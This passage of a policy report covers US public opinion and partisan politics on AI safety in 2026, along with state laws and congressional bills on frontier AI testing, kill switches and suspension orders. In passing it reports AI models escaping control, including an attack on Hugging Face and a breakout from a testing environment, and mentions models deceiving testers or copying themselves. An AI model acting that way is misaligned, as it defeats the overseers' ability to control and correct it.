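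In the Pew survey, only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% said China was ahead. Among Republicans, 17% put the United States ahead, despite Trump's claim that it is leading "by a lot". Voters who think the United States has no lead are unlikely to be persuaded by the argument that a joint halt would preserve an American lead.

### Trust in the government and the companies

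A halt would give federal officials wide discretion, and most Americans in both parties doubt that those officials would use it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in... | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
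| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Biden as president. Each party's supporters have more confidence in the government when their own party runs it, so their answers about AI regulation partly reflect their opinion of the president. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence rose by 20 points, more than twice as much as the share of Republicans fell. In an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted the United States (36%). A Democrat can want a pause and still worry about Trump's appointees deciding when it ends.

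Opinions of the companies changed in a similar way, but by less. In 2024 the parties distrusted them equally, and two years later they were 12 points apart. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies, found the same trend. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Party gaps had also grown for Nvidia and Meta.

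Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of one point. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A public fight with the president normally divides opinion of a company along party lines. Perhaps too few people had followed this fight, or people cared more about the products.

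Opinions about AI policy are less partisan than opinions about most other issues, but they still differ sharply by party. Annenberg asked people whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party said she would have done about the same as Trump, a much larger share than on those three issues.

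*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September with no named sponsor, suggests that many Republicans haven't yet connected their views on AI to their view of the president. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation. Asked which of the two Trump put first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety, and the rest weren't sure. Although 77% approved of Trump's performance overall, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% had no opinion. Those undecided Republicans could come to approve or disapprove once they learn where Trump stands.

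### How much AI matters to voters

A politician can lose votes by supporting even a very popular measure. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 want a law requiring an off switch and 20,000 don't. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a member of Congress who opposes the law loses 800 votes. If 5% of the opponents would change theirs, a member who supports it loses 1,000. Siding with the minority is therefore safer, because its members care more about the issue. Campaign donations can have a similar effect.

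Pollsters can measure how much an issue matters to the public by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Through 2025, only about 1% of Americans gave an answer about technology. That figure has probably risen since the escapes and warnings of 2026, but the main autumn polls mostly asked about AI by name, which tends to exaggerate its importance because respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 77% of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but many of them could have said the same about grocery prices.

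A Quinnipiac poll of registered voters, released on September 29, came closer to measuring the effect on votes. It found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). But a voter can prefer such a candidate on AI and still vote for the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

The same poll suggests that many voters had not formed a firm view of the parties on AI. When pollsters asked which party would do a better job on each of seven issues, 16% had no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six. Another 13% volunteered that the parties did not differ on AI, so 29% in total picked neither party, compared with 10% on the economy and 9% on immigration.

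This may explain why polls taken within a few weeks of one another differed so much on which party voters trusted on AI. Voters with settled opinions would have answered more consistently. A New York Times/Siena poll had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within its margin of error. Rothschild (2026) noted on September 15, in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, and Quinnipiac then had them ahead by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

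In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue than it was in June. After the midterms, Bernie Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", Newsweek reported. He had a reason to say so because he was campaigning for a pause, but political debate about AI had clearly become livelier since the spring.

Much of that attention went to effects of AI that people could see near home. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of adults opposed building new data centers in their area and 21% supported it. Among employed adults, 41% worried about losing work to AI, including half of Democrats and about a third of Republicans. A candidate can win votes by promising to block a data center or protect jobs without taking any position on superintelligence.

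## How an issue becomes partisan

Republicans and Democrats may agree about AI partly because few of them have heard their leaders disagree about it. Most people have no time to study a technical policy, so they often rely on party cues. If a leader they trust opposes a bill, they assume they would too. Without such cues, voters fall back on a caution about new technology or big companies that is common in both parties. Once leaders take opposite sides, voters who follow politics closely usually change their views first. Members of Congress then start to worry about losing a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate.

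### Climate change and autonomous weapons

In the late 1990s, nearly half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The scientific evidence had grown stronger in the meantime, so it can't explain why the parties moved apart.

The proposed policies had also become more specific and more expensive. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national limit on emissions with permits that companies could trade. When the House voted on such a plan a year later, only eight Republicans supported it. Cable news may have contributed too. *Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) examines how Fox News and MSNBC slanted their coverage of climate change, immigration and other issues on which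 the parties have diverged. Leaders, news coverage and the cost of the policies all changed within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Bipartisan agreement on climate change didn't always favor action. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones such as China. The two parties could also unite against an AI halt that left China out.

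Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, have not divided voters in this way. The University of Maryland found that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning them. Respondents had considered arguments on both sides, including the warning that enemies might gain an advantage. Overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%, without opening a party gap. Party leaders have given voters little to disagree about, since neither the Biden nor the Trump administration supported such a treaty.

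Until recently, AI safety was in a similar position, with widespread worry and few public fights between party leaders. But halting frontier development would cost companies and investors a lot of money, so a halt is more like the emissions plan.

### Four AI laws in three states

The most detailed study of how this happens with AI is by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey, a response rate of about 2%. They also went through the hearings and votes on AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a party split:

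- how a bill's supporters define the problem;
- which policy tool they propose;
- who speaks for and against the bill;
- which existing policy area it falls into.

Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it wasn't. Opponents disputed that there was a problem. After the bill narrowly passed a committee, its Republican sponsor offered to focus on transparency instead, and legislators removed that requirement. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. Bail insurance companies, which stood to lose business if courts relied on such software, also helped the bill. An industry that AI threatens can therefore bring Republicans to support regulation.

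The same year, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. In 2021 the state considered a bill requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview. The bill had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this opposition mainly to the stronger policy tool. But the bill also changed the subject from privacy to racial bias, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

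In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, the state passed a bill that stopped police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools while a working group developed rules. All six academics who gave evidence supported this bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

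The facial recognition law is the closest of these cases to a pause on frontier AI, and it shows that a moratorium doesn't have to split the parties. But it restrained government agencies, which many Republicans already distrust, whereas a halt to frontier development would restrain private companies.

Jacobson and colleagues call the most successful tactic "subsystem shopping". A subsystem is a policy area with its own usual allies, opponents and arguments, such as criminal justice or insurance. AI touches so many of these areas that a bill's supporters can often choose the one that divides the parties least. In Idaho, supporters presented the bill as a question of how government uses technology, and in Colorado they combined policing with schools. Senator Slotkin appears to have used the same tactic when she presented her proposed pause as a matter of national security.

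### How far apart the legislators were

The survey found small party differences on whether AI was a problem and much larger ones on what government should do about it.

| What state legislators thought | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | 3 |
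| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

*From the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22.*

About 43 of the 129 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. With groups that small, the margin of error on a party gap is roughly 16 to 18 points. The three largest gaps are too big to be chance. The smaller ones don't show that the parties agreed, because the real gap could be 20 points where the survey found six. The legislators who answered an email about AI may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

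The 36-point gap among politicians on autonomous weapons is much larger than the two-point gap among voters in the Maryland survey. The questions differed, since one was about the weapons' risks and the other about a treaty. Still, politicians may divide over an issue well before their voters do.

Republican legislators were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI, which is a bad sign for any halt that depends on a new federal department. But both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects, so scientists without ties to a company or campaign might be better advocates for a halt than chief executives.

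Even the agreement on mild rules may not last. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that it is partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a notice requirement as a first step while Republicans hope it will prevent stricter rules. If so, a bipartisan vote for transparency is poor evidence that the same legislators would vote for a pause.

The case studies include only laws that passed, not bills that died in party fights, so they probably make cooperation look more common than it was. In 2025, states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills, and just 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. All four cases also date from before ChatGPT, when AI companies had little experience lobbying the states.

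### Votes and sponsors

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 32 recorded votes on AI bills in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, including bills that never became law. On consumer protection bills, being a Republican lowered the estimated chance of a yes vote from 99.8% to 84%. There was no clear party difference on bills to promote economic development. A typical Republican was still very likely to support a consumer protection bill that reached a final vote, though most bills never reach one.

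Partisanship also grew faster in AI votes than in votes on other subjects. In the early years the parties divided less over AI than over most other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. There were only about eight AI votes a year, so one party-line fight like Colorado's could noticeably raise the average. These bills also weren't about catastrophic risk, so the trend may not apply to AI safety.

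A party can sponsor many AI bills without wanting to restrain the technology, so counting sponsors can be misleading. Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan found that Democrats were more active than Republicans on AI bills in Congress but also more positive about promoting AI, according to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*.

The partisan divide over AI has not always widened. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulation rose significantly between the surveys, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials wanted the government to regulate AI. Democrats remained more supportive, but the gap showed signs of shrinking. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a likely reason, which suggests that a vivid demonstration of AI's power can bring the parties closer.

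Which party holds power may also matter. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a repeated opinion survey, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. This is one change of power, so the timing could be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, some Democrats who now want to restrain AI could lose interest under a Democratic president.

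### Experiments on arguments and party cues

Surveys can't easily show whether voters follow leaders or leaders follow voters. Experiments can, because researchers decide at random who hears which message.

The largest such experiment on AI, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of arguments on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by an invented politician. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

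The researchers also offered all participants a choice of real online petitions. People who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign any of them, and the pessimistic statement made no clear difference. The statements mostly affected people who had believed the opposite, so opinions moved closer together. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the effects on policy views had disappeared.

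Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a political issue. Sophie Borwein and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion from a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, described in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). People who expected AI to replace workers wanted to restrict it, while optimists preferred help with retraining. These beliefs already partly matched party loyalties, and Borwein's team thinks politicians could easily exploit them. The two findings are compatible, because people's reactions to a statement from an invented politician don't establish how they would respond if a real leader made AI a test of loyalty.

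Experiments on other issues suggest that a real leader can have a large effect. In one by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill Trump endorsed (Particle.news, *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*). On some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. In two experiments by Ma and Miles (2025) on an imaginary trade agreement, support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

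People may follow their leaders less readily on a new issue that frightens them than on old ones like taxes and trade. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of how much Trump's opposition would reduce support for an AI pause.

Legislators respond to outside messages too. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Compared with an email about the think tank, expert information increased engagement by 28% and a story increased it by 34%. Ethical and economic framings did equally well. However, engagement measures attention to the emails, not support for a policy.

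### What conservative and liberal groups responded to

In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment as they listen to a message. The opinion research firm Engagious held two rounds of these tests, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its summary, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), doesn't state who paid for the research or how many people took part.

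One sequence of arguments worked with all four groups. It began with present problems, such as job losses, data centers and harm to children, then moved to AI systems escaping control and then to possible catastrophes. It ended with specific remedies, including government tests, incident reports, an off switch and tighter export controls on chips. This order fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that warnings centered on extinction have not mobilized people for long.

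In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a sizable effect on how plausible they found the danger, but the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

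Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

These dial tests cannot measure public opinion. Even if Engagious had chosen 40 people at random and 28 of them had liked a message, the margin of error would be about 14 points. Dial-test groups are usually not random samples, and people in a group may influence one another. Participants also hear a carefully written script for several minutes, whereas voters hear a few seconds of it along with attacks from the other side. Dial tests are useful for finding out why a message fails. The response to the three executives, for example, suggests that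 companies' warnings about their own products may do little to persuade conservatives.

### After a president takes a side

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave both parties a clear cue. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argued that the order had defined the two sides in the midterm campaign. Trump made his position even clearer in September, when he dismissed fears about AI. If the research on cues applies to AI, learning his position should make Republican voters less supportive of restraint and Democratic voters more supportive.

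The mildest measures could survive opposition from Trump. If his opposition turned one in five Republican supporters against each proposal, Republican support for mandatory safety standards would fall from 77% in the 2026 poll results to about 62%, still a comfortable majority. Support for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence would fall from 63% to about 50%.

Some Republican voters may not follow him. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and said they would oppose Republicans who tried to speed AI up. The institute campaigns against preemption of state AI laws, and voters often tell pollsters they will abandon their party and then don't. But Republican voters have rarely had to choose between their party and their views on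 AI, because AI has been a deciding issue in few elections.

The Sanders-Casar bill would probably activate all four triggers of partisan division because it uses the strongest available tool, creates a new federal department, faces opposition from much of the industry, and comes from two politicians on the Democratic left. Requiring government testing at the existing Department of Energy, with Republican sponsors and a stated national security purpose, would avoid most of these problems but fall well short of a halt. Supporters of a pause could adopt some of the same features, but they can't make the tool much milder without giving up the pause.

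Trump's influence could also help bring about a halt. If a serious accident or an agreement with Xi led him to endorse a pause, many of his supporters would probably accept it more readily than if Sanders had proposed it, though some Democrats might then turn against it.

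## What Congress and the states have done

Since 2023, Republicans and Democrats in Congress have written several bills together on the dangers of frontier AI, but neither chamber has held a floor vote on any of them. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and now have laws that apply to frontier developers.

### Hearings and forums in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, took up the idea in a September 2023 framework that proposed an independent body to license and audit developers of advanced general-purpose models. The framework was stricter than most later bipartisan proposals because the body could refuse to grant a license. But it was only a short outline, and the Senate never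 voted on it.

In the same month, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed forums on AI with another Democrat and two Republicans. At the first one, Schumer asked guests including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account they all raised their hands. The "roadmap" that the four senators published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, but mostly left it to committees to decide what companies should have to do.

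In 2024 the House created an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The task force produced a long report but no safety law. Both men later sponsored AI safety bills with members of the other party.

Congress can pass AI legislation by a huge margin when the harm is familiar. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and the House approved it by 409 to 2. Large technology companies supported the bill, and Congress had heard from victims, which it can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

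### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Because a budget reconciliation bill has to concern the budget, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States would have had to suspend their AI rules to get a share of $500 million in new funding.

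On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium clause. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, an article about the two parties' shared fear of AI, cites the vote. But the senators who voted to remove the clause had very different reasons, several of which had little to do with AI safety.

Some objected on states' rights grounds. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium because it would stop states from making their own decisions. A senator can agree with them and still oppose every AI rule a state might pass.

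Others wanted to protect children and artists. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress should not block state laws that protected children online until it had passed its own. Her state had also adopted a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices, an important issue in Nashville. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version of the clause with exemptions for both subjects. She then decided the exemptions were too weak and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the whole clause. If she had stayed with the compromise, the vote could have been close without any senator changing their mind about the dangers of frontier models.

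The margin is also misleading because the moratorium had already lost. Cruz voted to remove his own clause, since senators gain little by voting for a proposal that is about to fail. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, and he doesn't dismiss the dangers of AI. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 he rejected Trump's description of them as a hoax and suggested that the industry draft its own rules, some of which Congress could then put into law.

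Senators did not have to approve any safety requirements when they voted against the moratorium on July 1, and no state yet had a frontier AI law for it to suspend. The vote is good evidence that neither party wanted to take power from the states without getting anything in return. It is very weak evidence that 99 senators would vote to require testing of frontier models, and no evidence that they would vote to halt their development.

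### Preemption without a statute

Less than five months later, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. The final bill did not include it. The quick second attempt suggests that not all of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium opposed preemption in principle.

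Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what the administration did over the next year. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as Cruz's clause would have. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

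The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. That seems right as a general rule, because executive officials can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and a policy statement doesn't bind a court. As of late November, no court had ruled on the commission's theory.

The administration can still pressure a state without winning a case. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a milder one based mainly on notices, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May.

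The administration has put pressure on Republican states too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. The bill failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and defeated a sitting senator. His win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI regulation and still be elected, though many things can decide one local race.

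### Votes in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed the first major frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, had asked him to, so the argument over the bill was largely among Democrats.

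Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in California's legislature and about two-thirds in Illinois's. They could pass these laws without Republican votes, so the laws' passage is not evidence that the parties agree.

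New York's vote is more informative. In June 2025, its Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 and its Assembly by 119 to 22. Republican senators supported the bill almost unanimously, and Republicans in the Assembly split roughly in half. The bill went further than a transparency rule and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not include the prohibition.

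The New York vote is probably the best evidence so far that many Republican legislators will support a frontier safety law when it comes to a vote. But New York's Republicans are more moderate than most, were in the minority, and voted six months before Trump's executive order gave their party a clear cue. Like the other two laws, the RAISE Act lets companies keep training more capable models.

### Testing by the Department of Energy

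Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It would bar developers from releasing systems trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing program.

The bill requires companies to have their models tested but does not require the models to pass. If a model tried to deceive its testers, the department would have to write a formal report and recommend ways to contain the risk, but the bill would not let it stop the release. The rule also covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that refused to take part could keep using a model internally, though it would owe fines.

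The program's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including possible licensing requirements and monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". A halt could be one of those options, but Congress would have to pass another law to impose it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

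Hawley told reporters in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted the bill to put "a little more process around it". Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

### A kill switch

Lieu wrote his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. Developers would also have to be able to slow or suspend a model without shutting it down completely.

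The idea polls well and is easy to explain, so this is probably the easiest of these bills for a member of either party to support. A switch works only if someone notices the danger in time and the model hasn't copied itself to computers outside the company's control. It also applies to a model that already exists, so it would not slow work on the next one. Moran's support for a switch doesn't imply support for a pause; he wrote in September that "we need AI to flourish".

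### The Frontier Act

The most detailed of the bipartisan bills began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It combined safety rules for the largest developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The preemption drew objections from both parties. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups disliked it too. In an ArcaMax article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention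 to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on the states.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part separately as the Frontier Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also lists Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam as sponsors. Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step.

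Its duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the last three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A company that has spent $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would have to let a licensed outside organization examine its work continuously.

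That organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, which the break-even calculation for a halt also depends on.

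If the outside organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a company's development, release or internal use of the model. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A model could therefore stay suspended for 135 days before the first renewal. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

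The bill would give the government real power to stop frontier development, and three Republicans sponsored it. But each order would apply to one developer's model and depend on evidence of an immediate danger, so the bill would not stop a race in which every company seemed to be behaving well. It would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent a president from stretching the Defense Production Act to do so. That provision would conflict with the shutdown power in the Lieu-Moran bill, and Congress would have to decide which agency was in charge.

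The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, new models as strong as today's would therefore fall outside the bill. Its sponsors could easily fix this weakness. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, though Congress would have to approve it.

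As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. It gives no expiration date for the clause, although Roll Call was still describing a three-year limit in September. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and pass laws to protect children, which answers one of Blackburn's objections to the 2025 moratorium.

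### What each bill would let officials stop

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What officials could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The release of a model whose developer refuses testing | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A model that already exists | No floor vote |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), with two more from each party | Work on one model, for up to 90 days per final order | In two House committees since July 2026 |
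| Sanders-Casar bill | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | All advanced development until new rules are ready, and superintelligence permanently | Unveiled in September 2026 |

The first three bills have sponsors from both parties, and together they provide for testing, audits, incident reports and temporary orders against a single model. The fourth, the only one that would halt the industry, has sponsors only from the Democratic side. None of the four has shown bipartisan support in a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

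The privacy association IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as one of the few subjects on which AI legislation made progress in Congress in 2026. Lawmakers had the bills ready before the alarm in September.

### Congress after Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon had worked at AI companies for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, Coxon quit, gave up Anthropic shares and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

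Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sanders and Casar promised the bill they unveiled two weeks later. But one senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

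The warning drew new attention to old proposals and led to a few new ones. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, arguing that tests run by the industry were not enough. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill as early as the following week.

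The Senate majority leader, John Thune, confirmed on September 15 that he was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on one that the two had taken through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released a text, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, so the main dispute over the Frontier Act had reached the Senate as well.

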